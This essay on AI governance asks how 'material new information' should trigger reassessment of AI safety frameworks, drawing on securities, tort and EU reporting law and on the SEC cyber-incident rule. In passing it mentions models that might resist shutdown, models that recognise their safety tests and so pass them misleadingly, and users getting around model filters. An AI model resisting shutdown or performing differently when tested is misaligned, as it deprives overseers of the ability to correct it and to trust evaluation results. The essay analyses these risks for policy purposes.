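Suppose a framework promises a reassessment after "material new information", and a developer does nothing when researchers report a way around its filters. The developer says its staff have always taken the phrase to mean evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It could argue that the law lets it write its own criteria for updates, so its understanding of them should count. But the ordinary reader's understanding is the better guide, because the law requires the developer to publish its framework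 so that outsiders can see how it manages risk. If unpublished meanings were decisive, outsiders could not tell what the developer had promised, and the developer could excuse almost any breach by explaining what it had meant.

A securities case about self-driving cars offers some support. Executives at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had described its vehicles as both "fully driverless" and having "Level 4 autonomy", and Cruise argued that the two phrases meant the same thing. According to Pao and colleagues, a federal judge in Michigan disagreed in March 2025. The company's own understanding did not decide the meaning of either phrase. The judge measured the "Level 4" statements against the definition in an engineering standard, and reasonable investors would have taken "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

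The analogy to securities law is imperfect, because fraud law concerns how statements affect their audience, while a developer breaches its framework by what it does or fails to do. There is no engineering standard for "material", and if a developer leaves the word undefined in a document it wrote to satisfy a law, a court would probably use the general legal meaning.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to give each term the same meaning in all their documents, but also to keep reporting under AI laws separate from securities materiality. A company can follow both pieces of advice for the word "material" only if it says each time which reader or decision it has in mind, for example by writing "material to investors" in one document and "material to our risk assessment" in another.

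A developer that honestly misreads its own framework has less protection under SB 53 than one that makes an honest misstatement. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on false or misleading statements, but it has no equivalent exemption for failing to comply with a framework. A court could presumably still treat an innocent mistake as less severe when setting the penalty.

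Not every safety policy is enforceable in this way. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the duty may not cover the policy's promise to notify the board of noncompliance involving "a material safety risk". Even if it doesn't, a false claim by Anthropic to have followed the policy could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

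Developers can also avoid much of the dispute by promising a reassessment after "new information that our safety team considers material", because the law sets no minimum standard for what should trigger an update. An ordinary reader would understand that the team decides. A breach would then be hard to prove unless the team had found the information material and done nothing, or had never considered it.

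## Who should replace the reasonable investor when the harm falls on the public?

The reasonable investor is a poor judge of public danger because investors care about a disaster only as far as it affects their returns. An AI policy needs a reader who gives full weight to harm to the public. The best candidate is someone responsible for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, who has a safety researcher's knowledge and no stake in the developer's profits.

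### What shareholders can lose

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, slightly less than the valuation expected for Anthropic (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Its staff discover a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will cause $5 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value. A lawyer could plausibly call that immaterial to investors.

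Now suppose a $2 billion safeguard would remove the danger. It would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save shareholders only $1 billion, so they would be better off without it.

Insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer would charge for the risk every year and investors would notice the premium. But Anthropic warned in its share offering document that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover.

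News that extinction has become more likely would horrify an investor as a human being, but it would give them almost no reason to prefer one asset to another, because no asset is worth anything to a dead owner. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarks that the two will perform identically if the company kills everyone.

California's SB 53 also separates harm to the public from harm to shareholders by excluding lost equity value from property damage. If attackers used a model's expert help to kill 60 people, the attack could meet the law's threshold for harm even if the developer's shares rose.

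The opposing view is that large public harms also hurt investors, because a company that injures many people can expect lawsuits, fines, stricter regulation and fewer customers. Jia argues in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* that the existing test is broad enough to cover the material risks of frontier AI companies, including the risk that a failure in one widely used model spreads to all the businesses built on it. If so, a separate reader for public harm may be unnecessary. Four industrial disasters give some idea of how well the investor test works in practice.

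### BP, Massey, Vale and Boeing

In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. BP told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping, although it had internal estimates as high as 146,000. A government team later put the flow at more than 50,000. BP paid $525 million in 2012 to settle the SEC's charges over the low figure, and $175 million in 2016 to settle with investors who had bought its American shares after the explosion.

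Other investors sued over BP's pre-explosion statements about its progress on safety. In 2015, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let them sue as a class on the theory that they would not have bought the shares had they known the true risk. One reason was that some investors might have bought anyway. A fund manager can reasonably accept a somewhat higher chance of an oil spill for a good enough return, but the rig workers and Gulf fishermen don't receive that return.

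Two weeks before BP's blowout, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had praised its safety record and published misleadingly low injury rates. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey settled it for $265 million. Prosecutors charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, over statements made after the explosion that the company did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the charges about misleading investors and the SEC.

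In its sustainability reports, the Brazilian mining company Vale assured investors that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. In January 2019 one of those dams, at Brumadinho, collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had obtained fraudulent stability certificates and had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale settled the following year for $55.9 million.

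Boeing began making misleading statements about the 737 MAX after one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. According to the SEC, an internal review after the crash concluded that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing began to redesign it. But in November it issued a statement that emphasised possible mistakes by the pilots and maintenance crew, and called the plane as safe as any that had ever flown. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. In 2022 Boeing and its former chief executive settled the SEC's charges for $200 million and $1 million respectively, without admitting or denying the findings.

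These cases give the opposing view some support. BP's shares lost about half their value in two months, and the company eventually put the cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. Investors had good reason to care about the flow rate, because federal pollution fines depended on the number of barrels spilled and so turned damage to the Gulf of Mexico into a loss for shareholders.

But all four cases were brought after people had died. Shareholders who sue for fraud have to show that they lost money, and the share price usually falls only once the danger is public. The SEC does not have to show a loss, so it could in principle have sued Vale over its certificates before the dam broke, but it sued three years afterwards. Famous disasters are a skewed sample, though, because fear of such lawsuits may have prevented other accidents.

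Boeing's internal review was the kind of finding that should make a company reconsider whether its product is safe to use. An honest statement in November 2018 would have protected investors and might also have alarmed airlines and passengers. But the fraud rule would also have allowed Boeing to say nothing about the review, as long as it avoided misleading statements and had no separate duty to report.

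BP could also pay its $65 billion bill because it was worth much more than that before the blowout. We can therefore learn little from the cases about a harm that costs several times what the company causing it is worth.

### What AI developers tell investors

Companies selling shares to the American public must describe what makes the investment risky, so their offering documents show how a danger to the public looks to an investor. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX's 2026 prospectus disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to make sexual images of others without consent and sexualised content depicting children. SpaceX warned that the resulting inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of some markets, which it said had already happened. By saying so, SpaceX avoided the fault in Facebook's warning,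 which treated a past event as hypothetical. But the passage describes the problem the images create for the company without describing the harm to the people in them.

Investors also criticized the prospectus. SOC Investment Group complained that it omitted a post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group also objected that SpaceX had not discussed whether to test xAI's assets for a fall in value. Both objections are sensible for a shareholder, but a safety researcher would have asked whether the departed staff had been responsible for testing Grok or maintaining its safeguards.

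The prospectus Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026 has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. The section has more than four times as many words as the one in Meta's IPO prospectus, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

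The investor's perspective is clearest where these warnings end, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes several that close with regulation, reputational harm or damage to the business. Anthropic added that a serious accident involving another company's AI could hurt it too, through public backlash and sweeping new rules. This is good evidence for the opposing view, since it gives Anthropic's shareholders a reason to care even about a rival's safety.

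In another passage, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned that it might discover new capabilities only after deploying a model. The consequences it listed were safety incidents and the cost of withdrawing, retraining or modifying the model. That might satisfy an investor, but someone responsible for reassessing the risk would want to know which capabilities the tests are likely to miss and what harm the model could do before anyone noticed.

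Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic was. The New Republic noticed repeated mentions of existential risk, while thezvi thought the company mentioned it only briefly, treated most AI behaviour problems as ordinary technical ones and played down the danger "quite a lot". The 93-page length of the risk factors section does not settle this, because lawyers add risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and a danger can be easy to miss among so many.

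OpenAI's public record contains less to compare. In June 2026, the company announced that it had confidentially filed its own prospectus and had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The public can't read the risk disclosures in such a filing until the company publishes it, which SEC rules require at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors.

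Some facts matter to both investors and the public, but for opposite reasons. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. Faster automated research is then good news for shareholders but a warning for anyone worried about losing control of AI. The fact would meet the securities test either way, because good news can be as material as bad. But a company writing for investors would naturally explain how the research helps it compete and say less about how it affects the safety argument.

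Shareholders also have limited power to act on what they learn. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, states that Musk will control the election of the whole board for as long as he holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. A worried shareholder in either company can sell, but the buyer will have no more power to delay a model.

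Smaller announcements to investors seem to convey danger no better. Jia cites an AI Disclosures Project study of more than 7,800 company announcements about AI between 2022 and 2025. About two-thirds were positive, and the researchers found too few about risks, model failures and changes to safeguards. Most announcements came from ordinary public companies rather than frontier developers, so the study is only suggestive. In December 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on operations and consumer products. Those changes would help investors, but companies would still be writing the disclosures for investors rather than the public.

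### The reasonable person of tort law

Tort law already has a reader who takes account of harm to other people. In her article on the reasonable investor, Rose describes a formula by Judge Learned Hand for deciding whether someone was negligent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. A person who skips a precaution when B is smaller than P × L is negligent. In the earlier example, the safeguard costs $2 billion (B) and the expected damage is $5 billion (P × L), so a reasonable person would pay for it. The reasonable investor would skip it because shareholders would bear at most $1 billion of the damage.

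Hand's formula is one of several accounts of the reasonable person. Rose also mentions a Kantian account, which balances one person's freedom to act against another's freedom from injury, and a feminist account based on an ethic of care. A Kantian might refuse to let a developer justify a risk of mass death by pointing to the money it saved. But all three accounts give weight to people outside the company, so any of them is a better starting point than the reasonable investor.

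Jurors can usually judge ordinary care from experience. Rose explains that they are less able to judge specialised work, or new kinds of behaviour on which the community has not formed a view. In medical cases, the law therefore replaces the reasonable person with a reasonable professional in the same field, and jurors apply that standard using expert testimony. Assessing the risks of AI models is both new and specialised, so the standard for judging it needs a similar change.

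Rose proposes that the SEC or Congress define the reasonable investor. Legislators have an even better reason to define the equivalent reader for AI themselves, because that choice affects who is protected as well as how predictable the rule is.

### Materiality without an investor in Europe

European sustainability reporting comes closer to replacing the investor altogether. Under standards the European Commission adopted in 2023, a company has to report any matter that is material in either of two senses. Financial materiality concerns how social and environmental matters affect the company, and impact materiality concerns how the company affects people and the environment.

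A company judges the severity of a harmful impact by its scale (how grave the harm is), its scope (how widespread it is) and how hard it would be to remedy. If the harm has not happened yet, the company also considers its likelihood, but severity takes precedence over likelihood for possible human rights violations. A small chance of a massacre could therefore be material under this test, though probably not under the European test for inside information.

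For AI, the most useful factor to add is how hard a harm is to remedy. A developer can often repair a model's filters within days if users find a way around them, but it cannot get back the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once thieves have copied them. A test based only on expected deaths could score these two incidents the same, although the second leaves far less room to correct a mistake.

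The standards still let the company set its own thresholds for severity and likelihood. They also concern what belongs in a periodic report, so they do not specify how much a risk must change before a company should reassess it.

The regime has also shrunk. The original law would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which removes most of them. The negotiators kept both kinds of materiality. The main complaint was that reporting cost too much, especially for smaller companies, which is a poor reason for a few very large AI developers not to consider their effects on the public.

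### Four possible readers

An affected member of the public has the best moral claim to replace the reasonable investor. There is a precedent in medical law. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding on treatment, even if other doctors would not usually mention them. The court added that a very small chance of death or serious disability may well be significant.

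Unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, no individual can opt out of living in a world with a dangerous AI model. Most people also could not tell whether a new way of testing models undermines a particular safety argument. Asking what would matter to an ordinary citizen is a good way to decide what a developer should publish in plain language, but a much weaker way to decide when the developer should redo a technical assessment.

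A regulator has a public mandate and can require information that others cannot see. But it also has a limited budget and answers to politicians, and as the discussion of *Escobar* showed, an agency may tolerate things that are important. After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. If the agency's conduct had defined materiality, that estimate might have counted as immaterial.

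Safety researchers are more likely to understand what a result means. They know, for example, that a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. But they usually decide what to believe about a risk, not whether to accept it, so they may be fascinated by a discovery that changes no decision, or overlook a dull staffing problem that leaves nobody to monitor the safeguards. Many also depend on AI companies for their jobs, funding or access to models.

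The official who approved the deployment makes the relevant decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. These officials know which claims persuaded them, so they should recognise when one fails. They also have the worst conflict of interest of the four, because reopening the assessment may mean admitting a mistake and delaying a product.

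Because the reader is hypothetical, the law can give it the official's responsibility and the researcher's knowledge without the wish to protect past decisions. The California Legislature did something similar when it protected whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a danger if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is specific and substantial, even if their managers disagree.

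### Anthropic's test for redacted reports

Anthropic has already come close to adapting the securities test for AI. Its policy treats a risk report as "significantly redacted" if the company has removed information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall level of risk. The phrase "would consider important" is the one the Supreme Court chose in 1976, but the policy replaces the investor with a safety researcher and the decision to buy or sell with an evaluation of risk.

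The missing information must also leave someone who reads only the public version unable to "meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the company's conclusions. Like the total mix test, this condition measures an omission against what readers already have, but it may set a higher bar. A researcher might consider a deleted test result important and still have enough other evidence to reach a view. That result would probably be material under the securities test, but Anthropic could say the report was not significantly redacted.

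The test has a narrow function. If a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, Anthropic must have at least one outside organisation fully review a version with almost nothing removed. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, but judged that its new model had not. That distinction could be important because, on the wording of version 3.4, the judgment about the model seems to decide whether the review is compulsory.

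The test does not forbid any redaction or require Anthropic to reassess a model when new evidence appears. Nor does it determine what goes in the full report, which must include any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", a phrase that does not refer to an outside reader. Although the test refers to an external researcher, Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees apply it.

A second test of materiality applies in the review itself, after the company has decided that it needs one or its trustees have asked for one. The reviewers say whether any redaction is "material" to one of their substantive disagreements with the report. This is much easier to answer than a question about a hypothetical researcher, because it concerns real people and a specific dispute.

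Anthropic says these reviewers should have significant experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, know how such tests can mislead, and have incentives to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These are good conditions for the hypothetical reader too, and the last one excludes the company's investors.

### Wording the adapted test

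For a reassessment trigger, the decision in Anthropic's test also needs to change. The question should be whether the safety argument still holds, because a discovery can remove the developer's reason for believing its best estimate of the overall risk without changing the estimate much. For example, a developer may learn that a model can recognise its safety tests. The model may be as safe as everyone thought, but its good results are no longer much evidence of that.

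The reader should be someone who has to make that decision and who gives full weight to public harm, including how hard it would be to undo. They should know enough to understand the tests and should see the unredacted evidence. A reasonable reader would neither refuse to reopen a decision nor reopen it after every rumour. The Supreme Court's "substantial likelihood" standard can stay, since it sets no minimum probability for the disaster itself.

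Under a test constructed from these sources, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable, informed risk decision-maker would consider it important in deciding whether the safety argument still holds. No court or legislature has adopted this test.

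## What happens when companies judge materiality for themselves?

Whoever the reference reader is, the developer will usually apply the test first, because it sees the evidence before anyone else. Securities law also relies on companies to make the first judgment of materiality. Its record suggests that companies are often quick to report bad news but reluctant to call it material when they can disclose it less conspicuously.

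### Four business days after a decision

The closest precedent for a reassessment trigger is the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, which took effect on 18 December 2023. It added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which public companies use to report important events between regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must describe an incident's nature, scope, timing and actual or reasonably likely impact within four business days of determining that the incident is material.

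The four days start when the company decides that the attack is material, not when the attack happens. The SEC requires companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. One of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately postponing the meeting at which it would decide. A company can also report an attack under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events", without deciding whether it is material.

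At first, companies used Item 1.05, the mandatory item, too freely. The law firm Debevoise (2024), which tracks these filings, counted 11 companies that used it in roughly the first hundred days and found that they were reporting before they had analysed the financial impact. Microsoft, one of the 11, reported in January 2024 that hackers linked to a foreign state had taken emails from some of its senior managers. In the same filing, Microsoft said the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. Another law firm, Paul Hastings, reviewed the first year of reports and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact.

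If companies report every attack under a heading meant for material ones, investors can't tell which attacks to worry about. SEC staff tried to correct this on 21 May 2024. In a statement quoted in Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), they said that heading was for an incident "that is determined by the registrant to be material". They encouraged companies to use another item, such as Item 8.01, for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality was still undecided.

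Companies quickly changed their practice. Hunton, also a law firm, counted 24 companies that had used Item 1.05 by 5 December 2024. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports that by 11 February 2025 Debevoise's count was 26, and that 28 companies had used Item 8.01 since the staff statement. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), counting from April 2024, found a similar split, with 26 companies using the voluntary Item 8.01 and 15 using the mandatory Item 1.05.

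Debevoise's latest count, from May 2026, lists 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). If the two Debevoise counts are comparable, only three more companies declared an attack material in fifteen months, while about 22 more reported one voluntarily. Most voluntarily reported incidents never led to a finding of materiality.

An innocent explanation is that most attacks don't matter much to the investors of a large company. In August 2026 the jeans maker Levi's reported under Item 8.01 that an intruder had used deception to get into three employees' computers and had taken some corporate information. Levi's believed that no consumer data was affected, and its business was not interrupted. The attack may well have been immaterial. A less innocent explanation is that companies use Item 8.01 to protect themselves against accusations of secrecy without admitting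 that anything serious happened. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right, because nobody publishes a list of the attacks that companies considered and dismissed.

Investors may not lose much, since they learn of the attack under either item. An AI reassessment is different because a finding of materiality triggers it. A developer could announce that its filters had been bypassed without deciding whether the bypass was material, and it might then never check whether its safety argument still held.

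### The SolarWinds case

Companies will take a duty to judge materiality more seriously if they expect someone to challenge bad judgments. The SEC's best-known challenge of this kind in cybersecurity was its case against SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020, three years before Item 1.05 took effect. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security for fraud, claiming that they had exaggerated the company's security before the attack and played down the attack afterwards.

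In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He let the SEC pursue its claim about a statement on the company's website that described its passwords and access controls, because the SEC had alleged specific facts that contradicted the statement. He dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds had reported the attack, writing that they relied on "hindsight and speculation". The company had filed its first report only days after learning of the attack, while it was still investigating.

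The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025, so there was never a final ruling on the website claim. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reports that security executives and lawyers had widely criticised the case as an overreach, and quotes one view that the SEC was stepping back from being a "cyber auditor" without giving up enforcement. The lesson for AI is fairly narrow. A regulator will find it much easier to prove that a developer misdescribed its safeguards than that it misjudged an emergency in the first few days.

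The future of the cyber rule is also uncertain. In May 2025 banking groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. According to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, the groups argued that the rule confuses companies and investors, and that reporting an attack still in progress could reveal information useful to ransomware groups. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters about the petition from a manufacturers' association and several consumer organisations, among others.

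The SEC began a broad review of its disclosure rules in January 2026. In April, the American Bankers Association and four other groups asked it to repeal both Item 1.05 and the accompanying annual report on cyber risk (ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026)). They want to return to the older approach, in which companies decide how to disclose material incidents under general principles. In May, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and repealing its climate disclosure rules. Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) predicted more deregulation. The proposals it described in July did not include repealing Item 1.05, so the rule appears to have survived, though its main sponsor is no longer enthusiastic about it.

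### Restatements and quiet revisions

Accounting provides a longer record of companies judging their own mistakes. When a company discovers an error in accounts it has already published, it must decide whether the error was material. If so, it has four business days to announce, on Form 8-K, that investors should no longer rely on those accounts, and it must then correct and reissue them. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. Managers dread it because it can lower the share price, lead to lawsuits and cause people to lose their jobs.

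A company can make a "little r" revision when an error was immaterial to the old accounts but would distort the current year's figures if left alone or corrected all at once. It corrects the old figures the next time it publishes them, with no separate announcement. An AI developer that finds a flaw in a risk report has a similar choice between reopening the assessment immediately and correcting the flaw in the next scheduled version.

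Quiet revisions rose from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020, according to a March 2022 statement by Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant. Munter also said that some companies' materiality analyses seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial. But the total number of restatements had fallen every year since 2013. Better accounting controls could explain both the falling total and the rising share of quiet revisions, by catching errors before they became large, so we can't conclude from the percentages alone that managers were cheating.

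Research on individual decisions gives more reason for suspicion. Rachel Thompson's *Reporting Misstatements as Revisions* compared errors that companies had corrected quietly with the materiality criteria in the SEC staff's 1999 accounting bulletin. Many of the errors met at least one criterion, and the paper linked the choice of a quiet revision to managers' incentives. Meeting one criterion does not prove that an error was material, since the bulletin asks for a judgment about all the circumstances. But if companies judged materiality impartially, managers with something to lose should be no more likely than others to decide that an error was immaterial.

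Jonathan Pyzoha tested the effect of incentives in an experiment published in 2015, *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* He asked financial executives to respond to an auditor who proposed a restatement that would force executives to return some of their bonuses. Those with more incentive pay at stake were less likely to agree. The effect was weaker with a higher-quality auditor, which suggests that executives let their pay influence their judgment more when they expect to get away with it.

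Managers seem to respond to the size of an error as well as to their own interests. *Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2009) studied companies that corrected similar lease-accounting errors at about the same time. The companies could restate their old accounts or put the whole correction into the current period. Larger errors were more likely to lead to a restatement, as the rules intend. Managers' own interests probably matter most in close cases.

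The SEC changed this incentive with a rule it adopted in 2022. Executives at listed companies must now return bonuses that they would not have earned on the corrected figures, whether the company restates its accounts or quietly revises them, so calling an error immaterial no longer protects the bonus. A similar incentive could arise at an AI developer. If reopening an assessment delays a product launch and waiting for the next report does not, staff whose pay depends on the launch have much the same reason to wait as the executives in Pyzoha's study had to avoid a restatement. An AI policy could change that incentive by requiring the developer to answer the same questions about a flaw however it chooses to correct it.

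### Hindsight

Someone who reviews a materiality judgment later usually knows what happened next, which makes the judgment harder to assess fairly. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using the example of a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among participants who judged the decision in advance, 24 percent said the city should take the precaution. Others learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed. They had the same information about the risk, but 57 percent said the city had been negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

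The law requires courts to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time, but this experiment suggests that the instruction alone will have little effect. After a disaster, an ambiguous test result from six months earlier will look like an obvious warning. The developer may then be blamed for a reasonable decision, which it will have trouble defending unless it recorded its reasons at the time.

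For AI risk, the opposite error is probably more common. Suppose a developer dismisses a discovery that creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, and the developer's staff can easily conclude that they were right to dismiss the discovery. They may then dismiss the next such discovery with more confidence, although they have learned almost nothing about whether their judgment was sound. A written estimate helps here too, because colleagues can examine the reasoning without waiting for an outcome.

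### Disagreement about the same facts

Even without hindsight or a conflict of interest, people who look at the same facts can reach very different conclusions. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an exercise at an insurance company in which underwriters separately set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent. The underwriters were trained professionals with far more data to learn from than anyone has about AI catastrophes.

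Judges can also be wrong about what a reasonable person would think. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled on a police chase that had left the fleeing driver paralysed. Eight of the nine justices thought that, given a video of the chase, no reasonable jury could accept the driver's account. Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most agreed with the Court, but a substantial minority did not, and views varied with politics, race and income. Even if the majority was right about the chase, the Court was wrong to describe the minority's view as one that no reasonable person could hold.

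Stefan Padfield made a similar comparison for securities law in *Is Puffery Material to Investors?* (2008). He surveyed people about corporate statements that judges had dismissed as puffery, and many respondents thought the statements would matter to an investor. A survey answer is weak evidence of how someone would invest, and asking whether a statement is important may encourage people to say yes. But the judges had no evidence about investors and relied on their own idea of what a reasonable investor would ignore.

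Replacing the investor with a reasonable, informed risk decision-maker would not remove this kind of disagreement. An executive who decides alone would not learn that others disagree, but a developer could measure the disagreement by asking several qualified employees to judge a new finding separately, before they discuss it or learn what their managers think. If four out of ten consider the finding important, the developer would find it hard to argue that there is no substantial likelihood that a reasonable decision-maker would.

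### An AI-incident item on Form 8-K

Some researchers think the cyber rule has worked well enough to copy for AI. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a new Form 8-K item for material AI incidents and an annual report on how each company manages AI. They are the AI Disclosures Project researchers whose study of company announcements Jia cited. Their proposal relies partly on that study and partly on a claim about the cyber rule, and the evidence for the two differs greatly in quality.

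The study covers 7,856 Form 8-K filings by 1,741 companies. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text, rating about two-thirds positive, 18.4 percent negative and 15.1 percent neutral. Most of the filings concerned commercial matters such as contracts and financial results, and Strauss and colleagues say that safety rarely came up. The largest technology companies made very few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

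These figures show that companies mostly use the form to announce good news about AI. They do not show that companies hid material bad news, because the researchers had no independent list of AI incidents to compare with the filings. They also do not show whether filings on other subjects are less positive. Tone is also a poor measure of whether a filing discusses safety, since a company can describe a new safeguard positively. The project's earlier post, the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), said that safety rarely featured but acknowledged that the project had not yet fully analyzed the text.

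Strauss and colleagues say that the cyber rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked." They say companies now disclose attacks much faster and more comparably, and appear to spend more on the problem. But the source they cite for the rule's success is the 2023 SEC rule itself, which cannot show what happened after it took effect.

The filing record partly supports the researchers. Debevoise found that companies were reporting quickly, and Greenberg Traurig found that recent reports contained more detail about the affected systems and data, especially under Item 1.05. It is less clear that the reports are comparable, because companies now choose between a mandatory and a voluntary item based on their own judgment of materiality, which outsiders cannot check. Enforcement was also weaker than the researchers suggest. The SEC settled with Unisys and three other companies in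 October 2024 over misleading statements about cyberattacks, but those statements predated the rule, and the SEC abandoned the SolarWinds case a month after the paper appeared. The rule may well have brought news of attacks to investors sooner, but the record does not show that companies judge materiality well.

The proposed item is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk because a change or failure in an AI model triggers it only if there is a meaningful effect on "operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". A model that misprices loans would qualify, as would a long outage. A newly discovered way to get a model's help with a biological weapon might not, if nobody had used it and no customer had noticed. The proposal does list important changes to safety guardrails among possible material incidents, and it suggests an internal review if the rate at which users get around a model's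 filters jumps. But the company would then judge the result by its effect on the business.

*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) contrasts fears of a runaway superintelligence with the ordinary commercial risks of AI, and argues that only the commercial risks belong in corporate filings. Anthropic's prospectus warns about existential risk, which suggests that its lawyers disagree. The proposal still seems reasonable for investors in banks and insurers that use AI, and such companies would do most of the reporting.

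### Microsoft's case for discretion

AI companies have argued for more discretion, partly because regular reports take up safety staff's time. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission on the draft EU Code of Practice, makes this case. Microsoft's German subsidiary wrote it and sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register that the company has since updated.

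Microsoft objected to requiring developers to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. It said this requirement was "not risk-based" and would divert engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. It argued that developers should instead update their frameworks and Model Reports "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile". In April 2025, Microsoft made a similar complaint in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, arguing that some provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without a clear benefit.

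The complaint about resources is a serious one. Few people can run a good test for dangerous capabilities, and a report that repeats the last one wastes their time. The early Item 1.05 filings also show that companies under pressure to report will file documents containing little information. The developer usually knows first when something has changed. A fixed six-month schedule can delay the report of a sudden discovery and require needless reports on a model that nobody has modified.

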